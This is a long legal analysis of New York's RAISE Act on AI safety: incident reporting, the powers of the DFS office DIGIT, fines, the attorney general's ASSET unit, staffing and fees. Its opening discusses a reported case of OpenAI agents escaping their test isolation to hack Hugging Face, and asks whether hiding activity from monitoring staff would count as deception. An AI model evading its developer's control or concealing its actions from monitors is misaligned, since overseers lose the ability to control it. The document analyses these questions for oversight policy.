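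Whether these events count as the materialization of a catastrophic risk is harder to decide. The conduct fits the definition, which includes a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight and a model's evasion of its developer's control. But nothing in the account suggests harm anywhere near the definition's threshold of fifty casualties or $1 billion in damage. Someone could argue that a risk of this type had begun to materialize and that any resulting harm should count, however small. That reading would turn many minor cyberattacks by AI models into critical safety incidents, and it is hard to reconcile with such a high threshold.

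The remaining question is whether the agents used "deceptive techniques", which is arguable. They clearly got around OpenAI's controls, but the Act does not define the term, and a model that slips through a gap in its isolation has not necessarily deceived anyone. The case for deception would be much stronger if the model hid its activity from the staff monitoring it or misled them about it.

OpenAI might also rely on the exception for evaluations, but it covers only an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior in question. The behavior here is the use of deception against the developer, and OpenAI designed this evaluation to measure hacking ability. Asking the agents to hack did not amount to asking them to escape, so the exception should not apply. A company with a broadly worded test plan would have a better argument.

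The last condition is that the behavior demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Working together to break into an outside company would seem to meet it. But OpenAI had turned off safeguards for the test and could argue that the episode showed little about its models in normal use. This argument has some force for the products OpenAI sells, but less for the research model, because catastrophic risk under the Act includes risk from development and internal use.

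So the duty to report would probably depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. That is an odd condition, because Hugging Face would have suffered the same break-in either way. The company that would have to report an event also decides whether it qualifies, and DIGIT cannot easily question that decision if it doesn't know the event happened.

DIGIT might still learn of such a breakout from the next summary of risk from internal use. If OpenAI reassessed catastrophic risk after the breakout, and its tests counted as internal use, it would have to send a summary of the results. The summary could take up to three months, compared with 72 hours for an incident report, and would not have to describe the breakout.

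### What happens to a report inside the state

Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents through a mechanism that DIGIT must set up, which the Department of Financial Services says will be available once the law is in effect. Outsiders will often find it difficult to use because they must explain why the incident qualifies, and for deception, the information they need is likely to be in the developer's internal records. Employees are better placed to report, and they can also use a whistleblower portal run by the attorney general. In September 2026 the attorney general urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through this portal, which accepts anonymous complaints, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). Complaints made there do not go through DIGIT.

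DIGIT must review the incident reports that developers file and may review those from the public. The Act does not expressly require the office to review any other documents from developers, and does not specify what a review involves or what should follow from one.

DIGIT may choose whether to pass incident reports and internal-use summaries to the attorney general and other government bodies. The Act suggests considering factors such as the severity of the incident, any continuing risk and the need to coordinate with other agencies, and it lets DIGIT take account of trade secrets and security. If DIGIT does not pass on a report, the attorney general might never learn of the incident from the state's own files.

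From 1 January 2028, DIGIT must send an annual report to the governor, the leaders of both parties in each house and the senior members of two legislative committees. The report will contain anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents DIGIT has reviewed, anything else it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, other relevant developments, and any recommended changes to the Act. It must leave out information that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The Act does not expressly require DIGIT to publish the report, but does not make it confidential either, so the public should be able to obtain it.

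The first report will come a year after the law takes effect. If a serious incident happened in January 2027, legislators could wait until 2028 to read about it in the report. Anonymity will also be difficult because, with so few companies, readers could probably guess which one was involved in any incident described in detail. DIGIT may therefore feel obliged to publish little more than a count.

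### The argument over secrecy

Incident reports are exempt from New York's Freedom of Information Law, which lets the public request government records. The exemption still applies when DIGIT sends a report to another government body. It also seems to cover reports from members of the public, since it applies to any incident report that DIGIT receives under the section.

Bot Mutiny objects in its headline that the Act "Keeps the Reports From the Public". The complaint is fair, since EconoTimes notes that the law's aims include greater public access to information about what frontier models can do. People deciding whether to rely on a company's model would want to know that an earlier model had escaped the company's control. Secrecy also makes DIGIT harder to judge, because the public would have no way of finding out if the office received a worrying report and did nothing.

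The bill sponsors' announcement on the New York State Senate website lists expanded access to incident reports among the ways the law goes beyond California's. This claim makes sense only if it refers to access by government bodies. The legislative findings similarly describe disclosures in general as a service to "the government and the public," but incident reporting as a way to inform public authorities.

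The best reply to the criticism is that companies write fuller reports when the reports are confidential. Companies must report, but they can choose how much to write. A company that expected its report to appear in a newspaper or an injured customer's lawsuit would have its lawyers cut it to the minimum, but it might explain what its engineers got wrong if it expected only DIGIT to read the report. Some details could also help an attacker if they became public before other developers had fixed the same weakness.

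This is plausible but untested in New York, where DIGIT has yet to receive a report. The incentive to be frank may also be weak. Journalists cannot obtain the reports, but DIGIT can send them to the attorney general, who can sue the company.

Even if confidentiality improves reports, the exemption is broader than it needs to be. The Freedom of Information Law already lets agencies withhold trade secrets and information that could endanger someone's life or safety. The legislature could have relied on those exceptions, or required DIGIT to release an edited version of each report after a delay. That would have protected sensitive details while still telling the public that an incident had taken place. OpenAI published an account of the Hugging Face breakout, which suggests that companies can describe an incident publicly without disclosing everything.

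### Sharing reports with other states

In September 2026, Narayan proposed in the legal publication Lawfare that New York share its confidential reports with other states through a secure platform that already exists for financial regulation. The proposal relies on DIGIT's position inside DFS, which belongs to the community of regulators that such a platform serves. An office in the homeland security division would not have had that connection.

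Narayan argues that the plan needs no new legislation, and New York's law supports this. DIGIT may send incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities", a phrase that is not limited to bodies in New York. The Act lists the need to coordinate with other agencies as one reason for sharing. DIGIT could therefore decide on its own to begin sharing.

The summaries would be the more valuable part of the exchange, given Narayan's concern that serious risks may arise before a model reaches the public. A state official can read a released model's system card, but has no comparable source for a model that only its developer uses. California, New York and Illinois have enacted incident-reporting requirements, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and Illinois's law begins in 2027, as Chip Dispatch notes. Most other states have no such law and would gain the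 most from the exchange, because their officials may otherwise learn of an incident from the news.

Sharing reports with other states could make them harder to keep confidential. New York's exemption from public records requests protects copies held by its own agencies, but not copies held by other states. Another state's law might let the public request a report, and companies that feared this might write less. DIGIT must also take reasonable precautions to limit who sees the internal-use reports, which becomes harder with every state that joins.

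The platform might also reach the wrong people. Financial regulators are its natural users, but in most states they have no responsibility for frontier AI, and California sends its incident reports to an emergency agency. A bank examiner in another state who received a report about a model's escape might have no authority to act on it and no obvious colleague to pass it to. Sharing would also be one-way at first, because New York's law cannot require other states to send anything back. DIGIT could reduce these problems by starting with a few states that have named an agency for the work and can keep the reports confidential.

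## Which of a financial regulator's powers does the office have?

DIGIT can register large frontier developers, write rules for them and impose small fines. DFS has much broader powers over banks and insurers. The RAISE Act does not let DIGIT refuse a company permission to operate, send examiners to its offices or install a monitor there. It is unclear whether DIGIT can force a company to hand over documents. Only the attorney general can seek the larger fines, and must do so in court.

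| Power | Over a bank or insurer | Over a large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | DFS can refuse, suspend or revoke a license | Registration, which DIGIT cannot refuse or revoke on safety grounds |
| On-site examination | Yes, without any suspicion of a violation | No |
| Demands for records | Yes, by inquiry, examination or subpoena | No express power; a subpoena may be possible |
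| Binding rules | Yes | Yes, to implement the Act |
| Yearly certification by executives | Yes, for cybersecurity | Not in the Act; DIGIT could probably add it by rule |
| Consent orders | Yes | Probably, in registration and fee cases |
| Appointed monitors | Yes, usually through a consent order | No express power |
| Fines | DFS imposes or negotiates them | DIGIT: $1,000 a day for registration failures; attorney general: up to $1 million, then $3 million, by lawsuit |

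### The cybersecurity regulation as an example

DFS's cybersecurity regulation, 23 NYCRR Part 500, shows how these powers work together. It took effect in 2017, and DFS tightened it in 2023. It applies to anyone who operates, or is required to operate, under a license, registration, charter or similar authorization under the Banking Law, the Insurance Law or the Financial Services Law. Each firm must assess its cyber risk and base its security program on the results. An AI developer's safety framework also relies on the company's own assessment of its risks, but Part 500 adds minimum requirements, such as yearly penetration tests.

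If criminals get into an insurer's network, section 500.17 requires the insurer to notify DFS within 72 hours of determining that a cybersecurity incident has occurred. An incident qualifies if it is reasonably likely to materially harm an important part of the firm's operations, even if no harm has followed yet. The insurer must then give DFS any information the department requests about the incident and keep its report up to date.

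The RAISE Act's own 72-hour reporting period can start sooner, when a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred. But most types of incident must involve actual harm to be reportable, and developers do not have to update their reports.

By 15 April each year, a firm under Part 500 must also either certify that it materially complied with the regulation during the previous calendar year or admit that it did not. A firm that admits a failure must identify the sections it failed to meet and give a timetable for fixing the problems. Its highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer must both sign the filing, and the firm must keep the supporting records for five years. Signing gives both officers a personal reason to check whether the firm complied. The certificate also helps DFS, because it is often easier to prove that a certificate was wrong than to argue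 about how good a firm's security should have been.

DFS can also penalize companies for violating the regulation. Order Express, which had suffered a ransomware attack, agreed to pay $250,000 for failing to meet the regulation's requirements, not for the attack itself. DFS did not have to ask another agency to sue.

Registering under the RAISE Act does not by itself bring an AI developer under Part 500, because the act is part of the General Business Law, which is not one of the three laws that the regulation names. If the developer had a payments subsidiary with a DFS license, the subsidiary would have to comply. A developer's new model can also create work for the many banks that Part 500 already covers. In September 2026 DFS urged banks and insurers to keep up with new threats and said that the launch of powerful AI models can require them to update their risk assessments, according to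 Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks*.

### Registration compared with a license

A large developer must have a current disclosure statement to operate a frontier model, but it does not need DIGIT's approval, as it would under a licensing system. Under section 1428, in New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), it only has to file the statement and pay its share of the office's costs.

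A company that wants a DFS license to transmit money in New York has to satisfy the department about its finances and about the character and fitness of the people who run it, and DFS can turn it down. The department's virtual-currency license works in a similar way. DFS can also revoke a license it has granted. Section 646 of the Banking Law, in Counsel Stack's *Investigations, hearings and reports*, lets the superintendent investigate whether a licensee's conduct "would justify the suspension or revocation of his license".

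The RAISE Act gives DIGIT no grounds for rejecting a developer. DIGIT could presumably treat an incomplete form as not filed, but it could not refuse to register a company because of a bad safety record. It also could not cancel a registration because the company later broke its own safety framework or concealed an incident.

A registration can be revocable, and DFS already administers one that it can revoke. Under an Insurance Law provision published by FindLaw, a registered firm that fails to pay a penalty within twenty days can lose its registration, unless a court has put the order on hold. The legislature could have copied that provision into the RAISE Act but chose not to.

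Still, registration has some force. Operating without a statement is itself illegal, whereas a company that files late under many disclosure laws has only missed a deadline. That could help the attorney general ask a court to stop an unregistered developer. DIGIT's public list may also matter commercially, because a bank supervised by DFS might hesitate to buy services from a large AI developer that isn't on it.

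The penalty clause contains a drafting slip. It applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without a filing, but the Act defines only "frontier model" and "large frontier developer". A court would almost certainly read the phrase to mean a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer, since the clause would otherwise have no effect.

### Examinations and demands for records

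Examination is the core of bank supervision. Section 36 of the Banking Law lets DFS examine a bank whenever it considers it necessary, and sections 309 and 310 of the Insurance Law give it similar access to insurers. Examiners read internal documents, interview staff and test whether the firm's controls work as its policies describe.

DFS also has a simpler power over insurers. Under section 308 of the Insurance Law, it can send an authorized insurer a question about its business, and the insurer must reply promptly and truthfully. Much of supervision consists of exchanges like this, which require few resources and never reach a hearing.

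The RAISE Act gives DIGIT neither power. Its closest equivalent to the insurance inquiry is the requirement that each large developer name three contacts, the first of whom is "responsible for receiving inquiries" from DIGIT and other government bodies. The Act does not require anyone to answer those inquiries. A company would often reply, if only to avoid provoking a new rule, but DIGIT would have no clear remedy if the company declined.

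If a developer published a transparency report stating that a new model fell below its threshold for dangerous hacking ability, a bank-style examiner could ask for the full test results, look for tests the company had started and abandoned, and ask the engineers whether they had tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities. DIGIT would have the published summary, which it could compare with the company's framework, but a summary based on poor tests might still match the framework.

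The legislature can easily grant examination power expressly, as it did in Section 2404 of the Insurance Law. That section, in Public.Law's *N.Y. Insurance Law Section 2404*, empowers the superintendent to "examine and investigate into the affairs of any person" to determine whether that person has engaged in unfair insurance practices. For some kinds of health and accident insurance, someone who fails to respond in good faith to a request for information can face a penalty of up to $500 a day. The RAISE Act has no similar wording, which makes it hard to argue that the legislature meant to let DIGIT conduct examinations.

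DIGIT may be able to get some of this information through the registration form. The disclosure statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and the Act lists only the minimum. DIGIT could add a question about the company's testing staff, or perhaps ask for its unredacted framework. A company that left out required information would risk the daily fine.

The form would be a poor way to follow events, because it is due only every two years unless something material changes. A company could also argue that a clause about identity and ownership does not authorize a general demand for internal documents, and that argument would get stronger as DIGIT asked for more through the form.

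### Do DFS's general powers reach AI developers?

A subpoena, an order to testify or produce documents, might work better. The RAISE Act does not mention subpoenas, but the Financial Services Law gives DFS a general power to issue them. The question is whether DFS can use its general powers on a company that sells no financial product.

The law firm Alston & Bird wrote, before the March 2026 amendment, that DFS "now has direct regulatory authority" over large AI developers, including those outside financial services. This is correct for the duties in the RAISE Act, but DFS does not necessarily have its other powers over these developers.

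The best starting point for reading the office's powers broadly is section 301 of the Financial Services Law, in New York State Senate's *Powers of the superintendent* (2014). It gives the superintendent the powers conferred by the financial laws "or any other law of this state". That phrase includes the RAISE Act, so the Act's place in the General Business Law doesn't by itself exclude it. But section 301 covers only the powers that the other law confers, so the office's powers over AI developers still depend on what the RAISE Act grants.

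The RAISE Act gives nearly all of its powers to "the office", and lets "the department" charge the fees. New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that became the amended Act, defines "superintendent" but uses the word only to explain where the office sits and to whom it reports. A company could reasonably argue that the legislature therefore created an office with a short list of powers and did not put AI developers under the superintendent's authority. DFS could reasonably reply that an office inside the department acts for the superintendent, who is responsible for it.

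Most of the general powers fail for a simpler reason, which is that their own wording confines them to finance:

- Section 302, in New York State Senate's *Regulations by superintendent* (2014), authorizes rules and orders "involving financial products and services".
- Section 309, in New York State Senate's *Injunction to restrain violation of this chapter*, lets the superintendent seek injunctions against violations of the financial services, insurance and banking laws.
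- Section 408, in Public.Law's *N.Y. Financial Services Law Section 408*, allows penalties of up to $5,000 for fraud involving financial products and breaches of certain lending and debt-collection laws, and up to $1,000 for other violations of "this chapter", meaning the Financial Services Law.

A subscription to a chatbot is not a financial product in any ordinary sense. Section 104, in New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2014), defines a "financial product or service" in a partly circular way, as a financial product or service that certain firms provide or that someone sells to consumers. This leaves DFS some room to argue that the definition covers an AI agent that arranges loans or pays a customer's bills. If DFS won that argument, it could regulate the agent's financial service, but it would not gain power over how the developer tests whether the underlying model can help with biological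 weapons.

The subpoena power is different because section 306 does not mention financial products or regulated firms. It lets the superintendent, or a person the superintendent authorizes to conduct "a hearing or investigation", subpoena any documents "which the superintendent deems relevant to the inquiry" (New York State Senate, *Attendance of witnesses; production of documents and records*, 2014). The legislature put no subject limit in section 306, although it wrote one into the Banking Law's own subpoena clause, which covers only subjects related to the superintendent's duties and powers under "this chapter" (Justia, *Power of subpoena*, 2015).

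The wording of section 306 probably lets DFS use subpoenas in a dispute over registration. The RAISE Act requires DIGIT to give notice and hold a hearing before it fines a company for failing to file, and this would be the kind of hearing that section 306 describes. If a developer denied that its revenue exceeded $500 million, for example, the superintendent could authorize a DIGIT official to demand its accounts.

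DIGIT's power to investigate a safety incident is more doubtful. The RAISE Act directs it to "review" incident reports, and reviewing a report is not necessarily investigating the incident. Section 306 provides tools for an investigation but not the authority to start one. An agency that wants to enforce a subpoena generally has to show a New York court that it has authority over the matter, that the documents are relevant and that it has some basis for requesting them. A developer would dispute DIGIT's authority over the matter.

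DFS might look for that authority in section 404 of the Financial Services Law, which governs its financial frauds and consumer protection unit. Public.Law's *N.Y. Financial Services Law Section 404* extends the unit's work to "other laws pursuant to which the superintendent has investigatory or enforcement powers". The RAISE Act could count as such a law because DIGIT, which answers to the superintendent, can impose fines under it. But another part of the section, in Justia's *Powers of the Financial Frauds and Consumer Protection Unit* (2025), ties the superintendent's investigative authority to violations of the financial laws. It would also be strange for a financial fraud unit to investigate a model's escape from its developer.

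Which of these powers DFS can use on AI developers is unsettled, and no court can resolve the question until DFS tries to use one under an Act that takes effect in January. Most likely, DFS can subpoena a developer for a registration hearing, might be able to do so after an incident, and cannot use its bank examination powers at all. Even a subpoena power limited to registration hearings would carry some legal force, because disobeying a subpoena from the superintendent can be a misdemeanor, according to FindLaw's *Attendance of witnesses; production of documents and records* (2026).

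### What rules can DIGIT write?

DIGIT's rulemaking power raises fewer doubts because the RAISE Act grants it directly. Section 1429 authorizes the office to adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". The office also "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it determines they would facilitate safety and transparency. The section's examples are providing further information after an incident, sharing plans and protocols, and sending safety frameworks to the office.

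The more sensible reading of "may consider" is that DIGIT can adopt new requirements under the general grant in the previous sentence, since an agency needs no permission to consider something. Cautious lawyers would still have preferred "may adopt". Read literally, "may consider" lets DIGIT consider a requirement but not impose it, and a company that objected to a costly rule would certainly argue for that reading.

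If the sensible reading is right, DIGIT could fill several gaps in the Act. It could make developers update their incident reports, as banks and insurers must. It could probably also require a yearly certificate, signed by an executive, that the company had complied with its safety framework. A certificate is a kind of report, and the Act already forbids large developers from making false statements about their compliance. Under the new rule, a company could no longer stay silent on the subject.

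Rules could also clarify vague terms. DIGIT might explain how much detail a framework needs to describe matters "in detail", or how "deceptive techniques" applies to a model that gets around its developer's monitoring. Such definitions could affect how many incidents are reported to DIGIT more than a new fine would.

Substantive safety standards would be harder to defend. In September, Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that the governor said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch" to shut a model down. The Act requires companies to describe the safeguards they use and to follow those descriptions. A rule requiring every company to install a particular safeguard would add a different kind of obligation, not a reporting or publication requirement.

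New York's highest court enforced this sort of limit in *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), when it struck down a state health council's restrictions on indoor smoking, partly because the council had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature. A developer would probably cite that case against a kill-switch rule. LegiList's *S 10456* (2026) describes a bill from Gounardes, the Act's Senate sponsor, that would require the office to set minimum standards for frameworks, which suggests that he sees a need for clearer authority.

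DIGIT's power to write rules is also limited by how they can be enforced. The attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish or transmit a document required "under this article", which probably includes documents required by DIGIT's rules. But the Act has no general penalty for breaking a rule. If a DIGIT rule required companies to let its staff watch a safety test, a company that refused might face no fine, even if a court somehow accepted that the Act allowed the rule. DIGIT's rules will therefore be easiest to enforce when they require companies to publish or submit documents.

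The Act gives DFS fairly broad rulemaking power, at least over disclosure, but DFS's enforcement power extends only to registration and fees. Davis Wright Tremaine therefore exaggerates the enforcement power when it describes the Act as granting DFS "broad rulemaking and enforcement authority".

No proposed or adopted rule under the Act appears to have been reported by early December 2026. New York ordinarily requires an agency to publish a proposed rule and take comments for at least sixty days, so a rule proposed in December could not normally take effect before February 2027. Emergency rules are faster but temporary. Developers will therefore probably begin with only the statute and DIGIT's forms to guide them.

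### Consent orders and monitors

Much of DFS's enforcement against financial firms ends in a consent order, a settlement in which the firm agrees to pay a penalty and usually to change how it operates. Both sides avoid a hearing, and DFS can write detailed promises into the order and act again if the firm breaks them, which a fine alone would not allow.

Some orders require a monitor, an outside specialist who works inside the firm and reports to the regulator. In 2012 the British bank Standard Chartered agreed to pay DFS $340 million over its handling of transactions linked to Iran, and to accept a monitor in its New York branch. The monitor found continuing weaknesses in the bank's transaction screening that DFS might never have discovered from the bank's own reports, and in 2014 the bank agreed to pay a further $300 million.

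DFS can get terms like these because a bank that refuses to settle may face a hearing, further examinations and ultimately the loss of its license. DFS can also issue formal orders. Under the Insurance Law, for instance, the superintendent can order a person to "cease and desist" from certain unfair practices, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. Insurance Law Section 2406*.

DIGIT can probably settle its own cases, because New York's general law on administrative procedure lets agencies resolve hearings by consent order. But DIGIT's cases concern late forms, false information on forms and unpaid fees. A company facing a fine of $1,000 a day would be unlikely to accept a monitor in its laboratory to end the case.

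The attorney general is in a better position to get such terms. State law lets the attorney general settle a civil enforcement case by accepting an "assurance of discontinuance", a written promise to stop the unlawful conduct, and these settlements can include outside monitoring. A developer that had repeatedly broken its safety framework might agree to a monitor to avoid a public trial. The monitor would presumably report to the attorney general, and DIGIT would have to ask for copies of the reports.

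### Who can fine whom

The RAISE Act divides its penalties by the type of violation, and several accounts of the law run them together.

| Violation | Who acts | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A large developer has no current disclosure statement, or fails to correct false information in it | DIGIT, after notice and a hearing | $1,000 a day |
| A large developer fails to pay its fee on time | DIGIT, after notice and a hearing | The amount owed |
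| A large developer fails to publish or send a compliant document, makes a forbidden false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety framework | Attorney general, by lawsuit | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one |
| A smaller frontier developer breaks any of its duties | Nobody under the Act | None stated |

The daily fine does not apply to unpaid fees. The Act forbids a large developer to operate without paying its share, but it sets no surcharge for late payment. A company that withholds its payment can be ordered to pay what it already owed.

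The fine for not registering is also small, at $365,000 for a full year. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum at which the fine could apply, takes in that much in about six and a half hours. Bad publicity would hurt the largest developers far more than the fine, so the fine is likely to work mainly on companies that have forgotten to file.

DFS cannot impose a $1 million fine under the Act. The $1 million and $3 million ceilings apply to the attorney general's civil actions, while DIGIT may penalize certain disclosure and fee violations, as EconoTimes correctly reports. Chip Dispatch's headline about "$1M fines", on its report of the registration portal's opening, gives the mistaken impression that a company could owe DFS a million dollars for failing to register.

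The attorney general could, however, argue that the larger fine, of up to $1 million, applies to a company that refuses to register. The attorney general can sue when a large developer fails to "transmit" a document that the Act requires, and a company files its disclosure statement by transmitting it to DIGIT. The daily fine also applies "in addition to any other penalty" under the Act. The company would answer that the Act uses "file" for disclosure statements and "transmit" for other documents, and that the legislature set a special penalty for failing to register. The attorney general's reading seems slightly better, because the words "in addition" would otherwise have little effect.

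The Act does not specify how to count violations. Suppose a company fails to send DIGIT four quarterly summaries of risk from internal use. If each missing summary is a separate violation, the maximum penalty is $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the other three, or $10 million in all. If the four are a single continuing violation, the maximum is $1 million. A judge would have to decide which applies, because the Act says only that the amount should depend on the severity of the violation.

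The clause on lawsuits covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller one that hid a serious incident would break the law without facing any penalty under it. This gap matters because a young company with plenty of computing power and little revenue may also have the least experience of managing a dangerous model.

The attorney general may be able to work around some of these gaps. Section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law lets the attorney general seek a court order to stop a business from engaging in repeated or persistent illegality. The RAISE Act preserves remedies under existing law, so a start-up that hid several incidents, or a large developer that operated for months without registering, could face such a case. A judge might then order the company to comply, and could hold it in contempt of court if it refused.

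A developer would object that the RAISE Act mentions only civil penalties, while other parts of the General Business Law expressly provide for injunctions, as in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 774*. The legislature also deleted an injunction clause from the RAISE Act in the March 2026 amendment. The deletion is good evidence that the legislature did not want a special power to block models, but weaker evidence that it meant to take away a general power that the attorney general has over every business in the state.

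The Act does not let private individuals sue over violations. Someone injured by a model would have to sue under other law, such as negligence, and the developer could argue that another person or company was responsible.

### The attorney general's ASSET Unit

Attorney General James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit (ASSET) on 17 November 2026. It will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). Cristy Phillips, previously special counsel in the Attorney General's Economic Justice Division, heads the unit. It was still hiring when it was announced, EconoTimes noted, six weeks before the law was due to take effect.

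Besides the RAISE Act, ASSET will help enforce laws on chatbot conversations with users who have suicidal thoughts, on chatbot features that may harm children and on the distribution of intimate images, including those made with AI. It will also provide technical expertise to other investigators in the attorney general's office and develop policy proposals. Complaints about chatbots and fake images are likely to arrive far more often than evidence that a developer has broken its safety framework, and they will have identifiable victims, so the unit could easily come to treat catastrophic risk as less urgent.

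ASSET will, however, have some advantages over DIGIT. Section 63(12) allows the attorney general to issue subpoenas when investigating repeated illegality, so ASSET may be able to demand records that DIGIT cannot. It can also hear directly from employees through the attorney general's whistleblower portal. And it can compare a company's conduct with its published safety framework and sue without DIGIT's permission.

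ASSET will depend on DIGIT for the confidential filings. If a company's quarterly summary described a risk that its public transparency report had left out, the contradiction might be visible only to someone with both documents. DIGIT would have both but could not sue over the false statement. That power belongs to ASSET, which might never see the summary. Davis Polk accurately describes DFS and the attorney general as each enforcing certain provisions of the Act, but a case like this would need both. If the company were a bank, one department could notice the contradiction, send in examiners and impose the penalty.

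## Who staffs the office, and who pays for it?

By early December 2026, the state had publicly named one full-time employee of DIGIT, Marc Gilman, whose appointment Governor Hochul announced in September. Existing DFS staff have done much of the preparation for the RAISE Act, and a new research center based at Binghamton University is due to help review safety frameworks. Large frontier developers must cover the cost of administering the Act through a fee called an assessment. DFS does not appear to have published a formula for dividing the cost among them.

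### An office with a wider brief than the Act

Hochul announced DIGIT on 13 January 2026 in the State of the State address. Bloomberg Government's *Gov. Hochul Unveils New AI Watchdog Agency as NY Tech Laws Mount* (2026) described it as a new body under DFS that would oversee New York's AI regulations in general. The amending bill, which Bores had introduced a week earlier, never uses the name and gives the office no task beyond implementing the Act.

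DIGIT therefore has a broader mission than the Act gives it, but no broader powers. It could plausibly help with other state laws. Chip Dispatch mentions one on companion chatbots, already in force, and another on chatbots used by minors, which takes effect on 1 June 2027. But the attorney general's ASSET Unit already helps enforce chatbot laws, and the state does not seem to have explained what that would leave for DIGIT to do.

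Gilman is Deputy Director for the RAISE Act and leads the team within DIGIT that implements it. The reports of his appointment mention no director above him, so it is unclear whether anyone below the superintendent runs DIGIT as a whole.

### Gilman and the posts around him

Gilman was previously head of compliance at Theta Lake, a Californian AI security company. According to Spangler, the company's website describes him as a technology lawyer and an adjunct professor of compliance at Fordham Law School. His compliance work should have taught him how firms prepare documents for a regulator and where they are tempted to be vague, which is useful in an office whose main work will be reading documents. Testing AI models requires different skills, and Gilman will need other people for that.

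DFS advertised Gilman's post, *Deputy Director, Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety & Education (RAISE)*, in February 2026 and took about seven months to fill it. In August it advertised two posts that report to the deputy director: *Assistant Director for Policy, Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety & Education (RAISE)* (2026) and *Assistant Director for Operations, Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety & Education (RAISE)* (2026).

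| Post | Experience required, besides a degree | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Deputy director (Gilman) | Ten years, including three in technology roles; three years as a manager | Leads the team, coordinates the review of filings, prepares the annual report |
| Assistant director for policy | Ten years, including three in AI roles | Recommends policy, manages AI experts and policy staff |
| Assistant director for operations | Ten years, including three in technology roles | Plans staffing, budget and computer systems; oversees contractors |

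DFS asks for "demonstrated knowledge of artificial intelligence systems" in all three advertisements. An engineer who has trained large models would meet that description, but so might a lawyer who has advised companies on using them. DFS does not ask for programming skills or experience of testing models for dangerous capabilities in any of the advertisements. For the two assistant posts, a doctorate can replace seven years of experience and a law degree six, so DFS values the two kinds of training almost equally.

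The "AI experts" whom the assistant director for policy will manage are supposed to provide the technical depth. The advertisements do not specify how many there will be or what they must know, and those details matter more than their managers' qualifications. If a company reports in its quarterly summary that an internal model cannot evade monitoring, somebody at DIGIT has to know which tests would have revealed evasion and notice if the company did not run them.

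Recruiting such people may be hard. The assistant directors will earn between $127,507 and $160,911, plus $4,000 in the New York City area, which is far less than leading AI companies pay experienced researchers. DFS also does not sponsor work visas for these posts, and many people in the field are foreign nationals. It lists the operations job as permanent but the policy job as temporary, which is odd because whoever holds the policy job will manage the experts. Applications closed on 17 September, and DFS does not appear to have announced an appointment to either post by early December.

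Until more people arrive, the office depends on staff from elsewhere in state government. WRFA reported in September that DFS employees with expertise in technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI were already working on the Act, and that more full-time staff would join "in the coming weeks and months". The state's Office of Information Technology Services and its Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services are also involved.

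DFS has some capacity to lend the office. Insurance Journal's *New York Financial Services Regulator Launches New Platform, Boosts Staffing* (2025) reports that since 2022 DFS has set up its first data governance office and hired its first chief technology officer and chief risk officer. But DFS has had staff shortages, and its cybersecurity specialists also oversee thousands of banks, insurers and other firms. After a serious cyberattack by an AI model, they could be needed to deal with both the AI developer and the financial firms at the same time.

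### What the fee covers

Section 1428 of the Act charges large frontier developers "in pro rata shares" for the cost of administering it, including "all direct and indirect costs". The direct costs presumably include the registration portal and the salaries of Gilman's team, while the indirect costs are the department's overheads. DFS's rule on charges to banks, in Justia's *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations*, counts staff pay, lease costs and other overhead as expenses, so AI developers may also pay a small share of the department's rent.

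The fee covers only work under the RAISE Act. If DIGIT began overseeing chatbots for minors, DFS could not bill frontier developers for that work and would have to track those costs separately. But the Act does not limit the fee to the cost of overseeing the companies that pay it, so large developers will also pay for DIGIT's review of incident reports from smaller ones, which owe no fee. The fee probably does not cover the ASSET Unit, since DFS collects it to administer the Act and the unit's main job is to sue.

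It is less clear who has paid for the preparations. Developers have no obligations under the Act until 1 January 2027, but DFS was already building a portal and hiring staff in 2026. New York State Senate's *Assessments to defray operating expenses of the department* (2022), which is section 206 of the Financial Services Law, makes insurers, banks and virtual-currency firms share the costs that DFS cannot attribute to a single industry. Unless the state found money elsewhere, those firms may have been paying for the start of AI oversight. DFS could try to recover the money from developers later, but they could object that there were no obligations to administer in 2026.

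### Pro rata to what?

"Pro rata" means in proportion, but the Act does not specify in proportion to what. The older arrangements for financial firms are clearer. Under section 206, insurers pay for their own regulation in proportion to the premiums they received on New York policies in the previous calendar year.

For banks and virtual-currency firms, the same section lets the superintendent choose proportions that are "just and reasonable". The New York State Senate's *Assessments* uses the same phrase for pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that run prescription-drug coverage for health plans. The RAISE Act takes "pro rata" from the insurers' clause but leaves out the measure that gives it meaning. It also omits "just and reasonable", the phrase that gives the superintendent discretion over other industries. DFS will probably have to choose a measure anyway, because it cannot send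 bills without one.

DFS's rule for charging virtual-currency firms is a possible model. CryptoSlate's *Crypto Law Profile* explains that each firm pays a baseline amount for the cost of examinations, plus an amount that depends on its size. DFS classifies firms as small, medium or large by the value of the currency they hold for customers and their number of New York transactions. A version for AI developers could charge each company a fixed amount for handling its filings, plus a variable amount based on its revenue or users in New York.

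Total revenue would be the simplest measure, since the Act already defines large developers by revenue. But the Act counts affiliates' revenue, so Google would pay a large share because of its advertising business, even if its models required no more work from DIGIT than anyone else's. Equal shares would avoid that problem but would be hardest on companies that had only just passed $500 million in revenue.

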